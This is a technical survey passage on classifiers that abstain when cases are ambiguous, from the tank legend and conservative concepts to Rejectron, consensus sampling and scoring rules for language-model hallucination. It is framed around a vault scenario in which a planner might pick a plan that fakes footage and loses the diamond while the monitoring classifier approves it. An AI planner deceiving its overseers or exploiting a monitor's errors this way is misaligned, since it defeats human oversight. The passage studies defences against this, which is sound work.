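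Flint and colleagues anticipated a system designed to stop, and objected that it would have to answer the question "are my concepts sufficient to understand what's happening here?" Finding the exact point where someone's concepts stop being sufficient probably does require knowing a lot about that person's goals, but a classifier can stop before that point, wherever it is uncertain. If it calls a clear case ambiguous, it loses one useful answer but approves nothing unsafe. Stopping early does require the classifier to be uncertain. A fixed limit isn't enough, because a rule against using more than two actuators would still allow the plan that opens both doors.

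Sometimes the person who supplies the labels hasn't yet decided how to label some cases. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) considers someone labelling web pages as being about basketball or not. The task is easy until a page about basketball jerseys turns up. The labeller answers "I don't know" to this page and similar ones, until at some point they realise how to label everything about basketball clothing, which the paper calls an epiphany. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern with other topics, such as travel, where people came to separate decisions on photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

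In the simplest version of the mathematical model, there is one group of undecided cases. Each time the learner asks about a new case from it, there is a probability $\beta$ that the labeller makes up their mind about the whole group. The learner asks only about cases where the remaining rules disagree, and a reply of "I don't know" eliminates no rules. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the learner reaches its target accuracy after at most

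$$M + \overline{M} + \frac{3}{\beta}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

questions. Here $M$ is a limit on the number of questions needed with a labeller who knows every answer, and $\overline{M}$ is a similar limit for learning from the decided cases alone. The last term is the cost of waiting. It is about 131 questions if $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

An undecided labeller makes learning slower but not impossible, provided that, as the model assumes, a correct label exists all along and the labeller eventually finds it. The right label for basketball jerseys may well depend on whether the classifier is for a sports newspaper or a clothes shop, which agrees with what Flint and colleagues claim about goals. But the learner doesn't have to know the goal, because the labeller does and will apply it sooner or later. With a theft that nobody can understand, the labeller might never settle on a label.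 Then $\beta$ is zero and the formula gives no limit on the number of questions.

### Noticing that the labels have two meanings

A labeller who says "I don't know" marks a case as unclear for the learner. Detecting without such help that the labels could mean more than one thing is harder. Taylor and colleagues call this task *inductive ambiguity identification*. A system should detect cases that its training data leaves largely undetermined, and consult a person about those cases and as few others as possible. Their main example of a system that fails at this is the tank classifier that learned to recognise the weather.

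The story of the tanks is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict one another. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. In others it has to find tanks hidden in a forest, and in one it has to distinguish real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, the network actually learns the weather, the angle of the shadows in the morning and afternoon, or how the film was developed. Taylor and colleagues have the Soviet tanks in sunshine, while a professor quoted in the *New York Times* in 2017 had the American ones there. Taylor and colleagues cite Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) for the story, but the passage from that article quoted in *Detecting Tanks* is about woods with and without tanks, and already calls the story a legend. The story may have started as a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked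 about an early project at a conference in the 1960s. The project's researchers had chosen their photographs carefully enough to avoid the problem.

The agent that ran past the coin and the classifiers that judged birds by their backgrounds did make this mistake. But *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story makes the mistake seem more common than it is, and recommends using real examples instead. The story is still useful as a thought experiment, whether or not any army took the photographs.

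*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Arbital, uses the tank example to show why asking questions may not be enough. Suppose the network has learned to identify tanks by brightness and asks the user questions to find the exact threshold. It shows the user patches of random dots at various levels of brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the questions are for, answers "not a tank" each time, so the network ends up classifying only very bright pictures as tanks. None of its questions tests whether brightness is the right criterion.

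A person looking at the same photographs would probably ask, "Do you mean the tanks or the weather?" To help a machine detect this ambiguity, Arbital suggests retraining the learner without letting it use the concept it has already found, to see whether a substantially different concept also fits. DivDis later did something similar with its disagreeing heads. Another suggestion is to generate new examples of the learned concept and check whether they differ consistently from the real ones. If the network has learned only "bright picture", it will generate bright pictures without tanks, and the missing tanks will reveal the mistake.

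A reader commented that a fairly sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about a doubtful picture, so the difficulty might be getting the system to care about the ambiguity. Another replied that we can't assume this of a system that is still learning what a "user" is and what users want, because learning these concepts involves the same kinds of ambiguity. The reply seems right for a system that has to learn everything from labels. It is less convincing for a current language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about users and tanks before it is given any labelled photographs. Such a model may well identify the weather as a source of ambiguity, but it is much less clear whether it would identify an ambiguity that no person has written about.

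Other methods express ambiguity as a probability. If a classifier has a variable for how much the light matters, it can keep that variable uncertain and give a less confident answer when a picture shows a Soviet tank under cloud. Taylor and colleagues point out that including the right variables is difficult in practice. They also discuss *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Under certain assumptions, the set contains the true answer about 95% of the time, so an ambiguous case usually gets the set {YES, NO}. But the method assumes, roughly, that the cases could just as well have arrived in any other order, which is false when all the easy cases come before the hard ones. Even if the assumption held, a 5% error rate would be far too high for the vault.

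### Narrow concepts

A classifier may not need to find every ambiguity if it stays close enough to the examples that people have approved. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a new screwdriver. The simplest description that separates the two groups may also fit a screwdriver too tiny to use, which might be cheaper to make. The narrowest description fits only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, so the system can't make a new one. Taylor and colleagues want a description between these two, which they call a *conservative concept*.

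Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Below are four categories that fit, along with whether each includes some other numbers.

| Category | 7 | 9 | 21 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | YES | YES | YES | NO |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | YES | YES | NO | NO |
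| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | NO | NO | NO | NO |

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. If the learner allows all four categories, no number outside the original list qualifies, because the last category rejects everything new. If it drops that category for being a mere list, 7 qualifies and 9 does not. If it also drops the primes, 9 qualifies too. A conservative concept is therefore as narrow as the narrowest rule the designers allow, and they have to decide which rules to allow.

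Arbital applies the idea to an AI system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The training data consists of five burritos and five other things. A learner that looks for the simplest difference between the two groups has no reason to exclude poison, since none of the ten examples was poisonous. If somebody added a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the learner might still accept one containing ricin, and if they added that too, one containing radioactive iodine. Nobody can list every way to ruin a burrito, but a conservative learner would use the fact that none of the five good burritos contained poison, so people wouldn't have to think of each poison in advance.

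The concept has to apply to burritos rather than pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one. The system can also be conservative about how it makes a burrito. People normally make burritos by buying ingredients and cooking them, so a conservative plan would be to do the same rather than assemble one from single atoms. If the system did propose an unusual step, it could flag it for a person to check.

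*Learning a concept using only positive examples* puts a number on how unusual the results of a new method are. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that ordinary cooking produces the burrito $x$, down to the arrangement of its atoms, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the new method does. The *bits of unnaturalness* of the new method are

$$u = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

Suppose that a burrito $x$ does an amount of harm $c(x)$, which is never negative. Since $f(x)$ is at most $2^u b(x)$ for every burrito, the average harm under the new method satisfies

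$$\sum_x f(x)c(x) \leq 2^u \sum_x b(x)c(x).$$

For example, suppose a machine can make only one in a million of the burritos that ordinary cooking could produce, but makes those with the same relative probabilities as ordinary cooking. It has about 20 bits of unnaturalness and can be at most a million times as harmful as ordinary cooking. If one in a billion ordinary burritos is deadly, at most one in a thousand of the machine's burritos is. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what makes a burrito deadly, a useful property for hard cases.

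Almost any new method has a very high unnaturalness score. For example, a machine that cuts every vegetable into perfect cubes will produce harmless burritos that no cook would ever make. A system that had to keep the score low might be unable to do anything new, and the post acknowledges that it has no clear way to decide which departures from ordinary burritos are safe. The score also adds up over time. If a method has one bit of unnaturalness per burrito and makes each one independently, a hundred burritos together have a hundred bits, and the guarantee for the whole batch is worthless.

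A conservative concept makes dangerous cases rarer among those it accepts, but that may not help much when a system searches hard among them. Arbital warns that even a narrow and fairly simple concept may include a few dangerous examples, and that a system searching for the best example by some other standard may find exactly those. The same problem arises in the vault, where the search for plans finds the classifier's mistakes.

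### Inputs unlike anything in training

Instead of comparing rules, a system could measure how much a new case differs from the training cases and abstain if the difference is too large. Machine learning researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. A commenter in the thread suggested it as the natural way to know when to stop, and offered image generators as evidence that it could work. A generator trained on photographs of faces produces new faces and hardly ever anything else, so it seems both safe and able to go beyond its examples.

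Another commenter replied that producing faces and recognising them are different abilities. The obvious way to use a generator as a detector is to calculate how probable it would be to produce a given picture and reject the picture if the probability is too low. This can fail badly, for a reason that a biased coin illustrates. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads in a row. It is

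$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{400} \approx 10^{70}$$

times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet 1,000 heads in a row would be an astonishing result, while something close to 600 heads is what everyone expects. A detector that rejected improbable sequences would accept the astonishing one and reject the ordinary ones. In pictures, most of the improbability comes from random graininess, so a smooth picture with very little of it may get a high probability even if it looks nothing like a face.

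A better measure of strangeness would avoid this mistake, but it would still have to separate the differences that matter from those that don't. The classifier should still answer when a diamond lies in a new position in the vault, even though that differs from every training example. It should stop when it meets a mirrored dog, which differs from an ordinary one only in a way its owner can't see. One of the post's authors therefore thought the detector would have to measure distance "with respect to our values". Knowledge of the facts may be enough in many cases, as it is for the dog. But no general measure of distance can be enough, because the smallest visible change may be the disastrous one. In the vault, the plan with both doors open differs from an easy plan by a single actuator.

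### Too many rules or too few

A learner that stops at every possible ambiguity will never answer a hard case. For any rule that fits the labels, a second rule that gives the same answers on the easy set and NO everywhere else fits them too. The odd question about essays in child-level vocabulary is an example of such a rule.

Ambiguities can also arise by chance. Suppose a learner considers a trillion yes-or-no features of an essay, such as whether its fifth letter is a vowel, and each has an even chance of matching any given label. With 20 labelled essays, about 950,000 of these features match every label. With 40, about one does. More labels quickly eliminate these chance matches, but they don't resolve ambiguities caused by features that all the easy cases share.

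The commenter who proposed detecting the split between licence and experience acknowledged this problem. If the unlicensed and inexperienced pilots happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, the learner would need a reason not to ask whether the rule was about names. It has to dismiss most ambiguities as trivial, and any of those dismissals could be wrong. For example, somebody who knows no biochemistry may think it matters even less whether a dog's molecules are left-handed or right-handed than what a pilot is called.

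Flint and colleagues' claim about values is most plausible here. A classifier can be safe without any information about values if it stops at every difference from its training cases, but then it answers nothing new. To be useful, it has to ignore the differences that don't matter, and what matters depends partly on what people want. Flint and colleagues ask how the labels could have taught a system people's values, but the information doesn't have to come from the labels. Designers supply some of it when they choose the allowed rules, and a model trained on human writing has access to a great deal more.

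A list of rules can also be too short. A learner detects an ambiguity only if two of its rules disagree, so it can't detect a conflict with a rule it doesn't have. If all its rules for recognising tanks are about brightness, it will confidently misclassify an American tank in sunshine and never output $\bot$.

Taylor and colleagues regard this as one of the main obstacles to using such learners in the real world. They want a learner that can detect when the world contains patterns that none of its rules can describe, and then treat its answers as doubtful. Labels sometimes reveal the problem, as when a new label contradicts every remaining rule. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extended the "knows what it knows" framework to some problems where the true rule is missing, but the number of labels required can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. If all the labels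 come from the easy set, the contradiction may never appear, just as labels for pairs of actuators can't show that a group of three is dangerous.

Adding more rules to the list makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but it also means the classifier can settle fewer cases. The designers have to choose the list before they have labels for any hard cases. They will notice if the list is too long, because the classifier will keep abstaining, but they may not notice if it is too short, since the classifier may pass every test on the easy set and then answer hard cases without abstaining.

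## How much a classifier that abstains can still answer

If the true rule is on the list, a classifier that answers only the settled cases is never wrong, but it may rarely answer. How often it abstains depends less on the number of allowed rules than on how many of them each label eliminates. Li and colleagues describe a task with infinitely many rules in which a learner has to abstain only three times. An object lies at an unknown point on a map, and the learner must state how far it is from each point it is given. The first label narrows the object's location to a circle, the second leaves at most two possible places, and a third, from a point off the line through the first two, shows which is correct. The learner can then answer for every point.

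### A lock with twenty switches

A combination lock is at the other extreme. It has twenty switches, each up or down, and exactly one combination opens it. We can describe a combination by 40 yes/no features, two per switch, such as "switch 1 is up" and "switch 1 is down". Each allowed rule is a *conjunction*, which answers YES if every feature on its list is present. Each list gives one position for every switch, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rules, one for each combination.

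Suppose a learner meets the combinations one at a time, predicts whether each opens the lock or abstains, and then finds out. An untried combination is unsettled, because its own rule labels it YES and all the other remaining rules label it NO. If it doesn't open the lock, the learner can eliminate only that one rule. In the worst case, a learner that must never be wrong abstains 1,048,575 times. Pairing up $n$ features in the same way shows that learning a conjunction can take on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions, as Li and colleagues state.

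A learner that may guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes on any conjunction over $n$ features, or 41 for 40 features, even if the conjunction can also require some features to be absent. The learner starts by answering NO to everything. The first time the correct answer is YES, it records that case's 40 feature values as requirements, and then answers YES only to cases that meet them all. Each later mistake is a NO to a case where the correct answer is YES, and the learner deletes the requirements that case didn't meet. Each of these mistakes removes at least one of the 40 requirements, so there can be at most 40 after the first. On the lock, this learner makes a single mistake.

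All 41 mistakes are wrong NOs, because the learner always uses the narrowest rule that fits, as Find-S did in the water-sport example. Someone who worries only about wrong YESes can therefore use the guessing learner, because the million abstentions would protect them only from wrong NOs. But if the question is "Will the vault stay shut at this setting?", the guessing learner answers YES until it is wrong, and its one mistake is a wrong YES that opens the vault.

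These counts assume that somebody supplies the correct answer every time. Nobody does that for hard cases, so 1,048,575 is better read as the number of labels people might have to collect before a strict classifier could answer everything.

A classifier can abstain too often even when no opponent picks awkward cases. Suppose people try 1,000 combinations at random, none of them opens the lock, and the classifier must judge 1,000 more. It abstains on every new one, although there is about a 99.9% chance that NO is right for all of them. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that strict unanimity can lead a learner to abstain on every test case even when these come from the same source as the training cases. Rivest and Sloan required a learner to make no errors and rarely abstain. Kivinen proved in 1990 that meeting this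 requirement can take exponentially many examples even for learning rectangles, according to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020).

Noise makes caution more expensive too. A learner that has to state the chance of heads for a biased coin, to within one percentage point and with 99% confidence, can do so after abstaining on

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2(0.01)^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.01} \approx 26{,}492$$

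tosses. If it could observe the chance directly, it would abstain once.

The problem is even worse if the true rule is missing from the list. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, found that even linear rules can then require exponentially many labels. jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, a short note on predictors for high-stakes uses, concluded that "knows what it knows" guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

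### Allowing a few mistakes

Allowing one mistake is enough to solve the lock. In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum worked out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* how many abstentions a fixed number of permitted mistakes saves in general. With a million rules and one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give YES and how many give NO for each case. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it abstains.

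Each abstention then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so there can be at most 1,000 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake means that the true rule was in a minority of fewer than 1,000, so strict unanimity can finish the job with at most 1,000 further abstentions. The total is 2,000, compared with 999,999 for a learner that is allowed no mistakes. For $|H|$ rules and $k$ mistakes, the limit is

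$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}.$$

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions, for a million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

A learner allowed 19 mistakes can follow the majority every time. The problem is related to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, a person must try every floor in turn, but with two, they can skip floors until the first egg breaks. For a million floors, two eggs reduce the number of drops to about 1,414, and the same method lowers the limit of 2,000 abstentions to about 1,414.

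Counting the votes of a million rules is slow, and many sets are much larger. Sayedi and colleagues found quick methods for some sets. Suppose, for example, that some of twenty actuators are dangerous on their own, nobody knows which, and a plan is unsafe if it uses any of them. The learner sorts the actuators into dangerous, harmless and unknown. It answers "unsafe" if the plan uses a known dangerous actuator and "safe" if all the plan's actuators are known to be harmless. Otherwise, if exactly one actuator in the plan is unknown, the learner abstains and then learns from the label whether that actuator is dangerous. If two or more are unknown, it answers "unsafe". If that answer is wrong, all of them must be harmless, so the learner can reclassify at least two actuators after one mistake.

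With $M$ mistakes, this learner abstains at most $20 - 2M$ times, so each mistake lowers the limit by two. Its mistakes are also tolerable, because each one rejects a safe plan. The general method's permitted mistake can instead be a wrong YES, which accepts an unsafe plan, and an opponent who chooses the cases will make that mistake occur where it does the most harm.

Any learner that abstains at most $B$ times can be turned into one that makes at most $B$ mistakes by having it guess instead of abstaining. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that the reverse is not always possible, and the lock is an example. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) introduced a measure of how many abstentions a set of rules requires for a given number of mistakes. But all of this work assumes that the learner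 is given the correct label after each mistake. On hard cases it may not get one, so it could use up its allowed mistakes without knowing.

### Answering above a threshold

An older approach puts a price on abstaining. In a model that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs a fixed amount $\alpha$. If a classifier's preferred answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Answering is therefore cheaper whenever

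$$1 - p < \alpha, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \alpha.$$

If an error is as bad as a hundred abstentions, $\alpha = 0.01$ and the classifier should answer when it gives its answer a probability above 99%. Under this rule, it answers "stays shut" for nearly every untried combination of the lock, as most people would surely want.

The rule gives up the guarantee for any single case, and it works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. People can check this by counting on the easy set, but not on the hard cases. There, a classifier's 99.9% confidence that the display-case lock works may come only from the probability its designers gave working locks at the start. If such answers are right 80% of the time, their average loss is 0.2 and the classifier should have abstained.

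### Test cases from anywhere

*Learning When to Stop* explains that when the cases in use may differ from the training cases in any way, a guarantee must either assume some structure or let the classifier abstain on some cases. Goldwasser and colleagues chose to let it abstain. They still assumed that the true rule is on the list, but assumed nothing about how the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$ are related.

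The goal is a classifier that makes few errors on cases from $Q$ and rarely abstains on cases from $P$. The limit on abstentions applies to $P$, where nobody needs help, because no learner can promise to answer cases from $Q$ if these may be completely unfamiliar. The learner also receives a batch of unlabelled test cases. It needs the batch to detect an opponent who finds a single error and repeats it a thousand times, since each copy may look ordinary on its own.

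The algorithm, which they call Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ that fits all the labels.
2. Among the allowed rules that fit all the labels, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on as many of the unlabelled test cases as possible, ignoring test cases that the algorithm has already rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test cases, reject every case on which they differ, and go back to step 2.
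4. Otherwise stop. Answer with $h$ on all cases that are left, and abstain on the rest.

The true rule fits all the labels, so step 2 always considers it. When the algorithm stops, $h$ therefore disagrees with the true rule, and so is wrong, on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test cases. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test cases, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The algorithm never rejects a labelled case, because $h$ and every rival agree on all of them. It is therefore unlikely to reject many fresh cases from the same source.

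Under strict unanimity, the classifier abstains whenever any remaining rule disagrees with $h$, while Rejectron ignores a rule that disagrees with $h$ on only a few test cases. If the test cases are 1,000 different untried combinations for the lock and $h$ answers NO to all of them, each rival rule disagrees with $h$ on just one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Rejectron therefore answers all 1,000 and makes at most one mistake. If half of the test cases are instead copies of the same combination, the rival rule for that combination disagrees with $h$ on every copy, and Rejectron abstains on those copies.

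The guarantee depends on the *VC dimension* $d$, which is the largest number of cases for which the allowed rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For the lock, $d = 1$, since no rule answers YES to two combinations. With $n$ labelled cases, $n$ unlabelled ones and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and the rejection rate on $P$ is at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

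$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $d = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100,000 cases of each kind, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 3.2%, so up to 6.4% of test cases could get a wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general, since errors and rejections together must sometimes be on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

They also tried a simplified version on handwritten letters, training only on lower-case ones. Half the letters in the first test were capitals, and half in the second were nearly identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a leading method that sets its rule for abstaining without using the test cases, got 0.8% wrong on the first test and 76.8% on the second. The simplified algorithm trained a second classifier to tell test cases from training cases and rejected any case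 that was clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and few unnecessary rejections on both tests.

The error bound holds on hard cases however different their distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$, but the rejection rate on $Q$ can exceed the rate on $P$ by as much as the *total variation distance* between them. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. If no hard case appears in training, the distance is 1, and the algorithm may abstain on all of them. How many it answers then depends entirely on the allowed rules.

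Kalai and Kanade used Chow's penalties for errors and abstentions to let the learner choose which test cases to answer. For each possible set of abstentions, the learner calculates the highest total penalty it could receive if any one of the remaining rules were true. It then picks the set for which this maximum is lowest. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, and the test consists of ten different untried combinations. Abstaining on all ten gives a total penalty of 2. Answering NO to all ten gives at most 1, because only one combination can open the lock, so the learner answers. If the test is instead the same untried combination ten times, answering could give a penalty of 10, so the learner abstains.

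The average cost per test case is then at most

$$\alpha \cdot |P - Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

If a tenth of the test cases lie in regions that training never covered, $\alpha$ is 0.05, $d$ is 1 and $n$ is 100,000, the bound is about 0.0054, nearly all of it from abstaining on the unfamiliar tenth. For hard cases that never occur in training, the distance is 1 and the bound is just above $\alpha$. A classifier that always abstains has a loss of exactly $\alpha$, so the theorem guarantees a loss at most slightly higher than that, but doesn't guarantee any answers. It also no longer limits errors separately, since an average loss of 0.05 could mean abstaining every time or being wrong on one case in twenty.

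*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends these results to a learner that has the same two goals but doesn't need the true rule to be on the list. Its error bound includes a term for the best available rule's mistakes on the test cases, which nobody can measure without labels for those cases. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) compares rejecting single cases with accepting or rejecting the whole test set.

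Other recent papers consider cases that arrive one at a time, most from a fixed source but some inserted by an opponent. Every wrong answer counts as an error, as does every abstention on an ordinary case, but abstaining on an inserted case does not. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives a method whose total errors over $T$ cases grow roughly as $d^2T^{3/4}$, even if the learner knows nothing about the source. For $d = 1$ and a million cases, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, or 3% of the cases. This result holds if the opponent chooses the inserted cases in advance, but the general question is open for an opponent who reacts to the learner. According to *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), no method that starts without knowledge of the source can guarantee a total below the order of $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million cases.

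These learners get labels as they go. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) also considers a version in which the learner sees the correct label only if it answers instead of abstaining, which is the reverse of the "knows what it knows" framework. That learner has to risk mistakes to learn anything, and on hard cases it wouldn't learn anything even by answering.

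### Several theories or several models

Under strict unanimity, any remaining rule can veto an answer, however far-fetched the rule is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a system in which only theories that are still plausible have a veto. Each theory starts with a weight, assigns probabilities to what will happen, and gains or loses weight as evidence comes in. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but the chance of its weight falling to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. So if the true theory started with a weight of at least 1/1,000, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight is still at least 1/100,000.

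The cautious system keeps every theory above that limit and judges a plan by their worst prediction. Suppose "the lock works" has a weight of 99% and predicts a 0.1% chance of losing the diamond if both doors open. "The lock is broken" has a weight of 1% and predicts a certain loss. The weighted average is about 1.1%, which a careless owner might accept, but the cautious system rejects the plan because the worst prediction is 100%.

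Ignoring theories with tiny weights is less strict than requiring unanimity, because it can dismiss an odd theory, and it also works when the evidence is only probable. But there is a small chance that it has already dismissed the true theory, and it fails if that theory was never on the list or started with too little weight. It can also be nearly as strict as unanimity, since up to 100,000 theories can each have a weight of at least 1/100,000, and any one of them can rule out a plan. Nobody knows how to calculate the weights exactly for a large AI system.

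Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply the idea of agreement to models that write text or code. Their method takes several models, assumes that some of them are safe without knowing which, and chooses a number $s$ that it hopes are safe. One model, picked at random, proposes an output $y$. The method accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give to } y}{\text{average of all the models' probabilities for } y}.$$

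If the method rejects the output, it tries again, and it abstains after a fixed number of failed attempts. For example, with three models and $s = 2$, the method never accepts a piece of malicious code that one unsafe model would produce half the time and the other two would never produce, because the two lowest probabilities are zero. If the models would produce a harmless answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the method accepts it with probability 0.25/0.3, or about 83%.

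In each attempt, the chance of releasing a harmful output is no higher than the average chance among the safest $s$ models, so over $R$ attempts it is at most $R$ times that average. The method is attractive when an output is too complicated to inspect, because nobody has to recognise the harm. But it abstains often if safe models tend to give different answers, and it offers no protection if all the models share a fault. Classifiers trained on the same easy set may well share one, like the two networks that judged birds by their backgrounds.

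### How well language models abstain

A language model can write "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 collections of questions, many of them unanswerable because they leave something out or assume something false. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

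These models are now old, and the best models of late 2026 have far more knowledge. But the newer models' mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions suggest that they still need a way to detect their own errors. A model could abstain whenever its repeated answers to a question differ, though this would miss any error it makes every time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the guessing on how people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an abstention, so training and selecting models by such scores favours those that guess. They propose stating a confidence level $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability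 $p$ then gains by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > t.$$

At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. This scoring is Chow's rule written as an exam, with $\alpha = 1 - t$.

A comparison that OpenAI published with the paper illustrates the effect on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
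| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy, but it is wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. So a model can learn to abstain much more often while giving only slightly fewer right answers, though even the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

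The argument about scoring is convincing for questions with known answers, and *AgentAbstain* already fails agents that guess silently. On hard cases, though, nobody can tell which answers to penalize. People can train a model to abstain on questions they know are difficult or unanswerable, but they can only hope that it also abstains on a theft that no person would detect.

### A planner needs only one good plan

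Low coverage matters less to someone choosing a plan than to someone who has to judge every case. The owner of the vault needs just one plan that keeps the diamond safe. But a doctor can't pick only the patients whose symptoms are clear, and a librarian sorting Hungarian essays has to put each one somewhere.

Suppose we know that only pairs of actuators can be dangerous, and people have labelled as safe every plan with at most one actuator and all 45 pairs among the first ten actuators. Every plan that uses only those ten actuators must then be safe. There are 1,024 such plans, about 0.1% of the 1,048,576 possible ones, and 968 of them are hard plans that use three or more actuators and have no label. A classifier that abstained on all other plans would look useless in a test of coverage, but the planner could still choose freely among those 968 hard plans without any risk.

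This helps only if a settled plan also does the job. If the vault catches fire and the sprinkler is actuator 14, none of the 1,024 plans will put the fire out. If a share $q$ of the plans that would do the job are settled as safe and the planner examines $N$ of them at random, the chance of finding one is $1 - (1-q)^N$. With $q = 0.1\%$ and 5,000 plans, that is over 99%, but with $q = 0$ it is zero however many plans the planner examines.

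A longer search is harmless if every YES is settled and the true rule is on the list, because there are no wrong YES answers to find. The relaxed guarantees allow some wrong YES answers, and a longer search is more likely to find one. Suppose a classifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving each bad plan, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is about 1% among 100 bad plans, 63% among 10,000, and more than 99.99% among 100,000.

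The risk of choosing a bad plan depends on how the planner chooses between approved plans. If it picks one at random, its chance of picking a bad one is the share of approved plans that are bad, and examining more plans of the same kind doesn't raise that share. If it picks the plan that uses the fewest resources, and faking the footage takes fewer resources than guarding the diamond, it will pick a bad plan as soon as the classifier has approved one. Rejectron's guarantee holds even for a list of plans written by an opponent, but it allows a share $\varepsilon$ of errors. On a list of 10,000 plans with $\varepsilon = 1\%$, up to 100 answers may be wrong, and the planner's selection rule may favor those plans.

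The same thing can happen to a strict classifier if its list of rules is too short. Suppose that actuators 1, 2 and 3 are dangerous together, although no two of them are. The classifier still approves all 968 hard plans, because none of its rules allows for a dangerous group of three. Of those plans, 128 use all three actuators and lose the diamond, so a random choice fails about 13% of the time. A planner that uses as many actuators as possible will use all ten and lose the diamond. One that uses as few as possible will pick from the 120 plans with exactly three actuators, of which only one is bad.
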